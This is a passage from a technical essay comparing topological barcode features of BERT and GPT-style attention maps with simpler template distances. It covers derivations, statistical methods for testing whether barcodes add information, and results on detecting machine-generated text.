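
| Share *p* on [CLS] | H0 mean | Distance, rest on the token itself | Distance, rest spread evenly |
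|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In either case the distance is nearly proportional to the H0 mean, so a linear classifier that has one gains little from the other. They differ because only the distance depends on where the remaining weight goes. For these heads, the distance therefore contains slightly more information about the map, and it takes less compute.

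The H0 sum contains information about the length of the text that the template mass lacks. AlMarri notes that standardising the features does not remove this information. His formula for the token count requires division, but addition is enough for a head that meets the half-weight condition, because the H0 sum plus the off-diagonal template mass equals *n* − 1 (up to the small term *e*). A linear classifier given both numbers can therefore use length directly. If including the H0 sum alongside the template masses improves the classifier, the improvement may come entirely from the number of tokens.

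### Heads that attend to the previous token

Suppose that every token after the first puts more than half of its weight on its predecessor. All links between neighbours are then above 1/2. A link between non-neighbours can exceed 1/2 only if it involves token 1, which has no predecessor, so its weights are unrestricted. If token 1 puts 0.9 of its weight on token 5, the link between them forms a cycle with the four links that join tokens 1 to 5 in order. The maximum spanning tree leaves out the weakest link in this cycle, which may be a link between neighbours.

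The result therefore requires that token 1 put no more than half of its weight on any token from the third onwards. The tree is then the chain, and the H0 sum is (*n* − 1) minus the previous-token mass, and also minus $a_{12}-a_{21}$ if that difference is positive. GPT-style models always meet the condition. A BERT head that follows the pattern everywhere else but sends the attention of [CLS] to [SEP] would violate it. For next-token heads, the condition applies instead to the last token, which must not put more than half of its weight on any token other than itself and its neighbour.

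Stars and chains are two cases of a more general rule. Suppose every token except one puts more than half of its weight on some other token, its target. If following the targets from any token always leads to the exceptional token, and that token's own row does not interfere, the links to the targets make up the maximum spanning tree. In a GPT-style model a target always comes earlier in the text, so the path always ends at token 1. The H0 sum then depends only on the largest weight in each row. If *r* is the average of these largest weights,

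$$\text{H0 sum}=n(1-r)$$

The average *r* is one of the four simple statistics that AlMarri compares with barcodes. For GPT-style heads that concentrate their attention in this way, this average replaces the H0 sum even when the head follows no template.

H1 does not reduce so easily. For example, in a five-token GPT-style map, each token after the first might put 0.6 of its attention on its predecessor. Tokens 2 to 4 put the remaining 0.4 on themselves, and token 5 puts its 0.4 on token 2. The link between tokens 2 and 5 closes a ring of four tokens, and the H1 barcode has a bar from 0.6 to 1. If token 5 puts the 0.4 on token 3 instead, the new link closes a triangle, which fills in at once, so there is no H1 bar. The H0 barcode is the same in both cases. The template distances are also all the same, provided that neither token 2 nor token 3 is a punctuation mark.

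The two maps that Cherniavskii and colleagues plot for "There is snowing today" show the same contrast between chains and stars. The next-token head, in layer 1, forms a chain at a threshold of 0.1. A loop appears at 0.05, and the barcode has one H1 bar. The loop is a minor feature because its last link has a weight below 0.1, so its bar is no longer than 0.1. The [SEP] head, in layer 9, forms a star at a threshold of 0.5 and has no H1 bar, as expected when nearly every token gives [SEP] at least half of its weight.

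### What barcodes leave out

The barcode does not record which token is which. AlMarri points out that renumbering the tokens of a fixed attention map leaves the H0 bars unchanged, and the same is true of H1. Swapping the first and last tokens of the four-token star turns a [CLS] head into a [SEP] head with an identical barcode, while the distance to the [CLS] template rises from 0.18 to 0.97. (Moving words around in a sentence is a different operation, because the model then computes a new attention map.)

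A barcode can hide what a head responds to. In the direct-object head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT, objects attend to their verbs and most other tokens attend to [SEP]. Suppose the weight is 0.8 in both cases. An object then attaches to the tree through its verb instead of through [SEP], but its bar has length 0.2 either way. The barcode therefore doesn't depend on how many objects the sentence contains, but the [SEP] template mass falls by 0.8 for each one.

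Combining the two weights between a pair of nodes into one discards information about direction. *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (2017) proposes testing whether a method is sensitive to direction by swapping the two weights between one pair of nodes and checking whether the output changes. The clique complex, also called the Rips complex, fails this test. *A functorial Dowker theorem and persistent homology of asymmetric networks* (2016) also finds that the Rips complex is insensitive to direction, and uses rings whose links all run one way to show that the Dowker complex can detect such structure.

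*Preserving Orientation and Transition Order in Transition Network Analysis* (2026) studies transitions between activities such as "plan" and "consensus". Replacing the two weights between each pair of activities with the larger one removed both a two-way loop and a directed cycle of three activities, which a directed complex retained. Path homology, which also respects direction, found no loops at any threshold, so preserving direction doesn't guarantee that a method will detect a particular cycle.

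AlMarri's result on averaging covers a whole class of differences between attention maps that the symmetrised graph cannot contain. Adding any pattern of circulating attention to a map leaves the averages unchanged, provided that each gain in one direction matches a loss in the other, every row still sums to 1, and no weight becomes negative. With 20 tokens, 171 of the 380 independent ways a map can vary are circulations. Templates do detect circulation in his three-token example, where moving 0.1 of each token's weight raises the next-token mass from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the previous-token mass from 0.67 to 0.47. In GPT-style models the problem doesn't arise, because attention that runs only backwards cannot circulate.

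It is less clear that direction matters for classification. In *The Topological BERT*, Perez and Reinauer (2022) fed barcodes as images to a small neural network and tried several ways of combining the two weights. On CoLA, with BERT fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data, the MCC was 0.591 with the maximum, 0.595 with the average and 0.583 with a directed complex. They suggest that the directed version may have scored lower because the software produced images on different scales, so the comparison is not decisive. On film reviews, multiplying the two weights did much worse than the other choices.

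The barcode also omits the shape of the tree, as the star and the chain showed. Part of this loss is common to all H0 barcodes. Beers and Grindstaff explain in *Intrinsic Bottleneck Distance for Merge Trees* (2025) that a barcode records when a component merges but not which component it merges with. A merge tree keeps that information, and *Functional Data Representation with Merge Trees* (2021) describes how several merge trees can share one barcode. With four tokens, the bars can be the same whether the last merger joins two pairs or adds a single token to a group of three.

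A merge tree would still not separate a star from a chain. If the links in each have weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in order, tokens 1 and 2 merge first in both graphs, then token 3 joins them, then token 4. The merge tree records which groups join, but not which tokens the link connects. Separating the two graphs requires the spanning tree itself or a feature such as the matching number.

### What templates leave out

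Two maps can also agree on every template distance and have different barcodes. Take six tokens, of which the first is [CLS], the last is [SEP] and none is a punctuation mark. Tokens 1 and 6 attend only to themselves. Each of the other four puts 0.9 of its weight on a target and keeps 0.1. The maps differ in a single target:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2→4, 4→2, 3→5, 5→3 | 2→5, 4→2, 3→5, 5→3 |
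| Links of weight 0.9 | 2–4, 3–5 | 2–4, 2–5, 3–5 |
| H0 bars | 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1 |
| H0 sum | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Distance to [CLS] and to [SEP] | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Distance to current token | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Distance to previous and to next token | 1 | 1 |

No target is a neighbour, [CLS] or [SEP], so changing a target does not change any template mass. The sum of squared weights is 5.28 in both maps, so the distances are also equal. The four middle tokens form two separate pairs in map A and one group in map B.

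Together with the star and the chain, this example shows that neither set of features determines the other. It does not yet show that topology is needed to tell maps A and B apart, because AlMarri's statistic for the difference between the two directions is 0 for A, which is symmetric, and 0.1 for B, which is not.

Two eight-token maps can also agree on that statistic and still have different barcodes. Let tokens 1 and 8 attend only to themselves, and let each of the others again put 0.9 of its attention on a target token and 0.1 on itself. In one map the targets form two rings of three, 2→4→6→2 and 3→5→7→3. In the other they form one ring of six, 2→4→6→3→5→7→2. The maps have the same template distances and the same values for all four of AlMarri's statistics, but the H0 sum is 3.4 for the two rings and 2.5 for the single ring. The single ring also has an H1 bar from 0.1 to 1, while the rings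 of three fill in as soon as they form and leave no H1 bar. Only a feature that depends on how the links connect can separate these maps, but it need not be a barcode. Counting components at a threshold of 0.5 also separates them, giving four for the two rings and three for the single ring.

Rings of strong links like these cannot occur in a GPT-style model, where every target comes earlier than the token that attends to it. Template distances can still miss a simpler difference that the barcode captures. Suppose tokens 2, 3 and 4 have strong links to one another, and token 6 divides its weight among them. A division into 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 has the same sum of squares as an even split between two of them, so all template distances agree. The bar for token 6 has length 1/3 for the three-way division and 1/2 for the even split. The largest weight in the row also distinguishes the two cases.

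### Why the two may still predict alike

A classifier compares the maps that one head produces for different texts, and these may vary far less than the invented examples. If a head always attends to [SEP] and only the share of attention it places there changes from text to text, the H0 mean and the template distance both change with that share, as in the table for [CLS] above. They would then rank the texts in nearly the same order and give a classifier nearly the same information.

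Perez and Reinauer found some evidence that heads are this consistent. For one sentence at a time, they compared the barcodes of all 144 heads in fine-tuned BERT and drew a map that places similar barcodes close together. In the H0 maps for three example sentences, they circled clusters of 23, 30 and 59 heads. The second cluster contained 20 of the 23 heads in the first, where chance would give about five, and the third contained all 23. They report similar overlaps for many more sentences from CoLA. But they identified the clusters by eye in a projection, and a head can stay in the same cluster while its barcode changes with the text. The overlap fits the idea that a head's pattern is largely fixed, but doesn't measure how much of the remaining variation is in the pattern's strength.

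They also labelled each head's map by hand as diagonal, vertical, mixed or heterogeneous, and found no relation between these classes and the H0 clusters. By the derivations, a vertical and a diagonal head with equally strong links have the same H0 barcode, so H0 should group heads by strength and mix the patterns. The lack of a relation therefore may not be evidence that topology captures something other than the familiar patterns.

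In H1, the maps tended to separate vertical heads from heterogeneous ones. That also makes sense, although Perez and Reinauer used the plain graph, in which loops never end, for this comparison. When most of the weight lies on the star, only weak links remain to close loops, so a vertical head's loops begin late and have short bars.

Barcodes and template distances should differ most for heads whose targets depend on the text. The direct-object head is one example, and there may be many more among the maps that Kovaleva and colleagues classed as heterogeneous. For such heads, the barcode can vary while the template distances stay the same, or the reverse. How often this happens in real text, and whether the difference helps a classifier, are empirical questions.

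## How to measure what barcodes add to templates

Barcode features and template distances often classify texts about equally well, but they may still carry different information. On the 5,000 GPT-2 test texts of Kushnareva and colleagues, a classifier with barcode features was 84.2% accurate (790 errors) and one with template distances was 85.4% accurate (730 errors). With these accuracies, the two classifiers could disagree on as few as 60 texts, if their errors overlap as much as possible, or as many as 1,520, if their errors do not overlap at all. In the second case, at least one classifier is right about every text.

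A better test than counting disagreements is whether a single classifier does better with both barcodes and templates than with templates alone. Two classifiers that use the same features but learn from different samples of text also disagree about borderline cases, so disagreement alone would not show that barcodes add anything.

### The nested comparison

A nested comparison trains three classifiers on the same texts, with template features, barcode features and both, and scores them on the same held-out texts. The added value of the barcodes is the score with both sets minus the score with templates alone. Subtracting the barcode score instead gives the added value of the templates, and the two gains together have four possible readings:

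| Barcodes improve on templates | Templates improve on barcodes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either set is enough for this task and classifier |
| No | Yes | The barcodes are redundant |
| Yes | No | The templates are redundant |
| Yes | Yes | Each set contributes something the other lacks |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) likewise treats two representations as equivalent for a task only if neither improves on the other.

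Kushnareva and colleagues report scores for each feature set and for all features together, but not for templates plus barcodes. Their full set also includes the threshold counts, which already contain a coarse version of the H0 barcode. AlMarri compares barcodes with simple attention statistics but does not combine them, so neither paper measures what barcodes add.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is a worked example from biology that uses attention weights. It tested whether attention between two genes helps to predict which genes respond when another gene's activity is reduced. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-responding one. Attention alone reached about 0.70, well above the chance level of 0.5.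 But three simple properties of each gene, such as its variance, together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. The test covered almost 560,000 gene pairs, so it would probably have detected a useful gain.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test. Adding a sentence's probability to a classifier that already had the model's internal vectors brought no consistent improvement on CoLA or two other grammar datasets.

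### Unequal numbers of features

Barcode sets are usually larger than template sets. Kostenok and colleagues use 14 barcode features and 5 template features per head, which gives 2,016 barcode features and 720 template features across BERT's 144 heads. The combined classifier therefore has 2,736 inputs, while CoLA has only 8,551 training sentences. With so many inputs, a classifier can fit chance patterns in the training data, so the combined score can fall even if the barcodes contain information that the templates lack.

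The usual protection is a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression then minimises

$$C\sum_i \ell_i+\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training text *i*, *w* is the list of weights and a smaller *C* means a stronger penalty. AlMarri used *C* = 1 for both 1,440 barcode features and 576 simple statistics, and warns that identical settings do not give classifiers of different sizes equal capacity. A fair comparison chooses *C* separately for each of the three classifiers, using validation texts that are in neither the training nor the test set, and reports the number of features.

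The penalty can matter a great deal. In a pilot for *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026), a linear model without a penalty predicted quantities from 768 inputs, and for some quantities it did much worse than always predicting the average. The range of values tried in tuning may also be too narrow. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, tried seven values of *C* from 0.0001 to 100. In 45 of 120 fits, the best value on the validation data was one of the two extremes, which leaves open whether a value outside the range would have been better.

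A single *C* for the combined classifier can still put the barcodes at a disadvantage, because the templates may need a weak penalty and the barcodes a strong one. Using a separate penalty for each group avoids this. If the barcodes are useless, tuning on the validation data will tend to select a penalty that pushes their weights close to zero, making the combined classifier almost identical to the templates-only one.

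### Usable information

Conditional probing formalizes the nested comparison. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Conditional probing* to measure what a model's internal vectors reveal about a word beyond what a simple baseline does. It builds on the theory of usable information from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

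The theory starts with a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of classifiers that one is willing to use, such as all linear ones. If a classifier *f* gives the correct label *y* the probability $f[x](y)$, its log-loss on that text is $-\log f[x](y)$. The uncertainty that remains about the label *Y* once the features *X* are known is the lowest average log-loss that any classifier in the family can achieve:

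$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Write $X_T$ for the template features and $X_B$ for the barcode features. The usable information that barcodes add is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X_B\to Y\mid X_T)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X_T)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X_T,X_B)$$

Log-loss can detect improvements that accuracy misses. If the barcodes raise the probability assigned to the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy does not change, but the log-loss falls by 0.41 (using natural logarithms).

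Subtracting the score of templates alone from that of barcodes alone can understate what barcodes add. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Ambiguity is rare, so this representation scores worse than the word alone, even though everything it encodes is new. They found a milder form of this problem in ELMo, an older language model. Measured by subtraction, the part-of-speech information beyond the word itself fell from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. Measured by conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, because the word already supplied much of the information that was lost.

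The classifier family matters because computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information as the decrypted text but is of little use to a reader who can't decrypt it. Barcodes can therefore help a linear classifier even if they contain no information that the templates lack. Repeating the comparison with a flexible classifier, such as boosted decision trees, helps detect this. If the gain disappears because the templates alone now do as well, the barcodes probably helped only by doing a computation that the linear classifier could not.

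A gain can also be absent with one family of classifiers and present with another. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether the colour of each disc in the board game Othello can be predicted from the internal vectors of a transformer trained on the game. A list of where discs had been placed, ignoring later flips, predicted much of the board. Adding the internal vectors to this list changed a linear classifier's accuracy by −0.001. But a small neural network that read only the internal vectors was 89% accurate, while the placements alone allowed about 80%.

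Garg also criticises conditional probing for lacking an upper reference point. In one experiment, transformers estimated an effect from several simulated studies. When the data changed, the gain in R² (the share of variance explained) from adding the internal vectors fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest gain that the full input allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the vectors still captured about 95% of it. Without that upper limit, the vectors would seem to have become less informative. Similarly, one extra point of accuracy can mean more on a dataset where little improvement is possible. The best achievable accuracy for text detection or acceptability is unknown, but a strong fine-tuned model gives a lower bound.

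### When the measured gain is wrong

The usable information in the formula cannot be negative, because the family must include classifiers that ignore the barcodes. A measured gain can be, because it comes from classifiers trained on limited data. Let $L_T$ and $L_{TB}$ be the log-losses of the trained classifiers on new texts, and let $e_T$ and $e_{TB}$ be the amounts by which they exceed the best possible in the family. Then

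$$L_T-L_{TB}=I_{\mathcal V}(X_B\to Y\mid X_T)+e_T-e_{TB}$$

If the extra features make the combined classifier harder to train, $e_{TB}$ is larger than $e_T$ and can hide a real contribution.

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation for unrestricted prediction. It tested image models that use attention to combine the outputs of earlier layers, to see whether the spread of this attention helps predict the models' mistakes once their confidence is known. Across 24 trained models, adding the spread made the predictions slightly worse. The researchers then generated artificial labels in which the attention had a known effect of 0.010 nats, and their method recovered only 24% to 59% of it. A study that finds no added value for barcodes could run the same check by generating labels with a barcode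 effect of known size.

A comparison with templates alone is still necessary even if real barcodes are compared with shuffled ones, in which each text gets the barcode features of another text. Shuffling gives both classifiers the same number of inputs, but real barcodes could beat shuffled ones without adding anything to templates. For a head that always attends to [SEP], the H0 mean closely follows the template distance, so the real barcode repeats a useful input while the shuffled barcode is only noise. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with attention values, where the real ones beat shuffled ones but did worse than confidence alone.

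### Testing the texts on which two classifiers disagree

Suppose the combined classifier is right about 0.5 percentage points more of 8,000 test texts than the classifier with templates alone. The gain is 40 texts, and whether it could be chance depends on how often the classifiers disagree. Let *b* be the number of texts that only the combined classifier gets right and *c* the number that only the template classifier gets right. If the two are equally accurate on average, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, and *b* − *c* varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test therefore uses

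$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With 400 disagreements, 220 favour the combined classifier and 180 the other, so *z* = 40/20 = 2.0. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With 1,000 disagreements, the split is 520 to 480, *z* is 1.3 and the probability is about 21%. If a test ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of texts, it would give *z* = 0.9 in both cases at about 85% accuracy.

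Small test sets can reveal only large gains. AlMarri's out-of-domain set has 497 sentences. If two classifiers disagreed on 50 of them, one would have to classify 14 more sentences correctly than the other, a difference of 2.8 percentage points in accuracy, to reach *z* = 1.96.

MCC is not an average over texts, so it needs a different method, such as a paired bootstrap. This draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and computes the difference in MCC between the two classifiers. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the difference. AlMarri points out that an interval containing zero does not show that two classifiers are equally good. To conclude that barcodes add nothing of practical value, one has to decide beforehand how large a gain would matter and show that the interval excludes gains of that size or larger.

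Both methods assume that the texts are independent, but CoLA sentences from the same linguistics publication often illustrate the same construction. When AlMarri resampled whole publications instead of single sentences, the interval for BERT's out-of-domain MCC widened from 0.46–0.62 to 0.29–0.67. The wider interval is a rough estimate because there were only six publications.

The methods also treat the trained classifiers as fixed. In one trained model, Liang and colleagues found an apparent effect that had a 3.8% probability under chance, but the probabilities for two other models of the same design were 48% and 70%. If the attention maps come from a fine-tuned model, the comparison should be repeated with several fine-tuned versions.

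### Classifying on what templates cannot predict

Another control removes the part of each barcode feature that the templates can predict. A regression model predicts the feature from the template features, and the classifier receives only the remainder, which is the actual value minus the prediction. To compute the remainders, one splits the texts into parts and predicts each part with a regression trained on the others. A flexible regression applied to its own training texts can memorise their barcodes and remove real information along with the redundant part.

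If the remainder predicts the label on new texts, the barcodes contain information that this regression could not derive from the templates. If it does not, the barcodes probably seemed useful because of what they share with the templates. But a remainder that is useless alone can still help when combined with the templates, for example if a high remainder indicates machine-written text when the [SEP] mass is high and human text when the [SEP] mass is low.

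If the regression and the classifier are both linear, giving the classifier the templates as well as the remainder produces the same result as the nested comparison, apart from the effect of the penalty. This is because any weighted sum of templates and barcodes is also a weighted sum of templates and remainders.

A linear regression can miss much of the predictable variation. In Kendiukhov's study, a linear model of the simple gene properties explained 3% of the variation in attention scores, while boosted trees explained 23%. After Kendiukhov removed the predictable part, attention lost about three-quarters of its above-chance ability to identify known regulatory links. The relationship between barcodes and templates is also probably nonlinear, because template distances involve a square root. The regression should therefore be able to fit nonlinear relationships. It should also include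 text length as an input, because otherwise the remainder may reflect little more than the number of tokens.

### Shuffling the rest of the map

Surrogate maps provide a control that needs no regression. A surrogate keeps an attention map's weights at every position that any template marks and randomly rearranges the others within each row. In a GPT-style map, the rearrangement must use only earlier tokens. Every row still sums to 1, and the template masses and the sum of squared weights don't change, so every template distance computed from the weighted map stays exactly the same. Three of AlMarri's four simple statistics also stay the same, and only the difference between the two directions can change. The eight-token maps with two rings and with one ring in the previous section are surrogates of each other.

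One then computes barcodes from the surrogates and repeats the nested comparison. If surrogate barcodes improve on templates as much as real ones do, the gain does not depend on how the remaining weights connect the tokens, and may come from text length or the sizes of the weights. If only the real barcodes help, the gain depends on those connections. Kendiukhov used a related control that kept the number of links per gene and randomised the rest. The randomised networks had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the real ones, so most of the apparent signal came from the number of links per gene.

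A single surrogate adds random noise to the barcode, which could make the real barcode look better than it is. Averaging the features over many surrogates of the same map reduces this noise. The real value minus this average is also a useful feature, because it measures how far the map departs from a random arrangement with the same template distances.

Even a clear advantage over surrogates would not prove that the classifier needs topology. Suppose a head sends much of its attention to one noun in each text. No template marks that noun, so shuffling scatters the attention it receives over other tokens and changes the barcode. But the largest column total of the map would have shown the same pattern with less computation. Short sentences are a different problem because the templates leave little to shuffle. For a token in the middle of a ten-token sentence that ends with a period, the six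 templates leave only four positions in the row to rearrange. In a four-token input they leave at most one, so the surrogate is identical to the original.

### Choosing heads without using the test set

Researchers often look for the heads whose barcodes work best, but if they choose among BERT's 144 heads by test score, some will look useful by chance. If no head's barcode adds anything and the heads' results are independent, on average three or four heads will still exceed *z* = 1.96 and the best will reach about 2.6. With 8,000 texts and 400 disagreements, a *z* of 2.6 is an apparent gain of 0.65 points. The same problem arises when researchers choose layers, thresholds or barcode features by test score.

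Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the head on one part of the data and scoring it on another, then rotating the parts. Kendiukhov used it to choose among 18 layers of a gene model. Attention in the selected layer predicted the effects of reducing a gene's activity slightly better than the plain correlation between genes did, but the correlation was better at predicting the effects of increasing it.

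## Detecting machine-generated text

The most direct evidence on text detection is still a 2021 experiment by Kushnareva and colleagues, because it scored barcodes and template distances separately on the same texts. They ran at most the first 128 tokens of each text through BERT without fine-tuning it, computed features from the attention maps of all 144 heads, and fitted a logistic regression to separate human from machine text.

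They used three datasets, each half human and half machine text:

- WebText: web texts collected through Reddit, and texts by GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. There were 40,000 texts for training and 5,000 for testing.
- Amazon: product reviews, and reviews by GPT-2 XL, which has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. There were 10,000 texts for training and 8,000 for testing.
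- RealNews: news articles, and articles by GROVER, a model built to write news. The numbers of texts were the same as for Amazon.

The four baselines were a classifier using the frequencies of words and word pairs, a linear layer on the [CLS] vector of frozen BERT, an acceptability score based on how well BERT predicts the words of the text, and a fully fine-tuned BERT. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

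| | WebText | Amazon | RealNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Frozen BERT, [CLS] vector | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| BERT acceptability score | 78.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Barcodes | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Template distances | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Threshold counts | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| All three groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

Machine-generated text was much easier to detect in WebText than in Amazon or RealNews, possibly in part because GPT-2 Small generated the WebText texts with pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's full probability distribution and so occasionally picks very unlikely ones. The machine texts in WebText have a vocabulary of 532,000 items, compared with 220,000 for the human texts. In Amazon the two vocabularies are about equal, even though GPT-2 XL also used pure sampling. In RealNews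 the machine vocabulary is smaller than the human one, and GROVER used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. WebText also had four times as many training texts as the other datasets and the smallest generator.

Kushnareva and colleagues emphasise that their features beat the baselines without fine-tuning and match fine-tuned BERT. Template distances alone achieve most of the gain over those baselines. On WebText, they beat the best baseline without fine-tuning by 6.6 points, compared with 8.9 for all features together. The gains are 1.7 and 1.8 points on Amazon, and 5.4 and 6.7 on RealNews. Barcodes alone do almost as well as template distances, with gains of 5.4, 1.0 and 4.6 points on the three datasets. Attention maps clearly contain information that the simpler baselines miss, but a classifier can get most of it from template distances, without topology.

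### Barcodes against templates

Template distances scored higher than barcodes on all three datasets, by 1.2, 0.7 and 0.8 points. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, these gaps would have standard errors of 0.7 points on WebText and 0.8 on the other two, so none of them is convincing by itself. Combining the three gives a *z* of about 2.1, and a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Templates may therefore have a small but real advantage. A paired test would probably be more sensitive, but it requires the classifiers' answers for each text. The template group uses only five numbers per head, while the barcode group contains seven kinds of summary for each of two barcodes.

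The largest difference between the groups is on WebText, where threshold counts beat barcodes by 2.7 points, almost four standard errors. Since the component counts are a coarse version of the H0 barcode, the advantage probably comes from the other counts, such as the number of edges or directed cycles. But threshold counts had the lowest accuracy of the three groups on Amazon, so they are not always a better summary of the map.

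Adding both barcodes and threshold counts to the templates raised accuracy by 2.3 points on WebText, 0.1 on Amazon and 1.3 on RealNews, or 115, 8 and 104 more correct answers. No classifier used only templates and barcodes, so these gains may come from the threshold counts alone.

If extra features never reduce accuracy, the published scores limit how much barcodes can have added. A classifier with templates and barcodes then cannot be more accurate than one with all three feature groups, so adding barcodes to templates gains at most 2.3 points on WebText, 0.1 on Amazon and 1.3 on RealNews. If the classifier already has the threshold counts as well, the limits are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 points, because templates and counts together should be at least as accurate as counts alone, which score 86.9% on WebText. The assumption may not hold exactly, because extra features can also lower accuracy, especially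 with only 10,000 training texts.

The public code of Kushnareva and colleagues already computes both groups of features, so the missing comparison would require fitting only one more logistic regression.

### What the H0 sum detects

On WebText, the H0 sum alone gave 82% accuracy, only about two points less than all barcode features together. Kushnareva and colleagues call it the key feature. In the heads they plot as examples, human texts tend to have smaller H0 sums, so their maximum spanning trees are heavier. The researchers conclude that BERT concentrates its attention on the "skeleton" of the sentence structure for human text and spreads it more evenly over all edges for machine text.

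In a head dominated by [SEP], a heavier tree mainly means that more attention goes to [SEP], which need not have anything to do with sentence structure. The four heads that Kushnareva and colleagues give as examples are in the eighth to tenth layers of BERT, where most of the attention goes to that token. Human text may simply cause these heads to attend more to [SEP]. A tree can also become lighter because tokens attend more to themselves, even if the other edges do not share the attention more evenly.

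One could easily test these explanations by training one classifier on the [SEP] distances alone and another on the current-token distances alone, then comparing both with the 82% from the H0 sum. If the [SEP] distances did as well, the key topological feature would add little to a single template. Kushnareva and colleagues report only the combined score for all five templates, which do not include current-token attention.

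Text length probably contributes little to the 82%, since it could help only because some texts have fewer than 128 tokens. In WebText, the average length is 593 for human texts (standard deviation 177) and 515 for machine texts (standard deviation 322). If these figures are in tokens and the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, about 11% of machine texts and 0.4% of human texts fall below 128 tokens. A classifier that labelled those short texts as machine-written and all others as human would be right only about 56% of the time. In the Amazon data, human and machine texts have almost the same average length and spread.

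### Larger GPT-2 models

A detector is more useful if it also recognises text from generators it was not trained on. Kushnareva and colleagues trained their classifiers on WebText and text from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), then tested them on text from GPT-2 Medium (345 million), Large (762 million) and XL (1.5 billion). The classifier with threshold counts lost less accuracy than the baselines on text from the larger models, although fine-tuned BERT had been slightly more accurate on text from GPT-2 Small.

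Kushnareva and colleagues describe this result only for threshold counts, not for barcodes or template distances, but they infer from it that the shift in the H0 sum holds for different generators. The inference has some support, because the component counts partly reflect the H0 barcode, but the classifier may have relied on edge counts or directed cycles instead. Checking this would require training a classifier on the H0 sum alone and testing it on the larger models.

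The test also covers only four generators, all from the same model family and using the same sampling method. The result is evidence that the threshold counts still work when model size changes, but a detector in practice may have to handle text from models with different training data and sampling methods.

### Later detectors

Several later detectors apply topology to embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for the tokens, instead of to attention maps. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) treats the token vectors of a text as points in space and estimates how many dimensions the points fill. The vectors come from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and the texts have about 300 tokens. The method takes samples of increasing size *n* from the points and finds the total length of the shortest tree that connects each sample. This length is the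 H0 sum again, now based on distances between vectors. For points that fill *d* dimensions, it grows roughly in proportion to $n^{(d-1)/d}$. Plotting its logarithm against log *n* gives a line with slope $\kappa=(d-1)/d$, so

$$d=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}$$

A slope of 0.9, for example, means 10 dimensions. A logistic regression then classifies the text from this one number.

The estimate is less reliable for short texts. *Short-PHD* (2025) adapts the method to them by inserting off-topic content before the analysis. It needs no labelled training texts and outperformed the original dimension estimate on short texts. *TopFormer* (2023) addresses the harder problem of identifying which language model wrote a text.

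These results are not evidence about whether barcodes add information beyond the templates. The previous-token and [SEP] templates describe where attention goes, so they have no equivalent in a cloud of token vectors. The dimension method also discards [CLS] and [SEP].

Kostenok and colleagues reused the WebText data with GPT-2 texts, but they fine-tuned BERT as the detector and used features of attention maps to predict which of its answers were likely to be wrong. They kept up to ten of the most informative statistics from each group (graph counts, barcodes and templates), which worked better on CoLA than averaging each statistic over all heads. This limit would also make a comparison between barcodes and templates fairer, because neither could benefit from having more features.

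The most recent detector based on attention maps does not use topology. *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) averages the maps of all heads and layers of a language model and gives the result to a small image-recognition network. For GPT-style models, the network receives blocks of 128 by 128 tokens along the diagonal. These blocks include local patterns such as attention to the previous token, but only the first block includes attention to the first token of the text.

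They tested the detector on RAID, a collection of human and machine texts from many generators and domains. They used a separate detector for each of four generators, with attention maps from a model of the same family, and accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 99.0%. About two-thirds of the texts were machine-written, so always answering "machine" would be 67% accurate. Attention maps are therefore still useful for detection, but the experiment did not test whether topology helps. It included neither barcodes nor template distances, and averaging over heads removes the differences between heads that both kinds of feature depend on.

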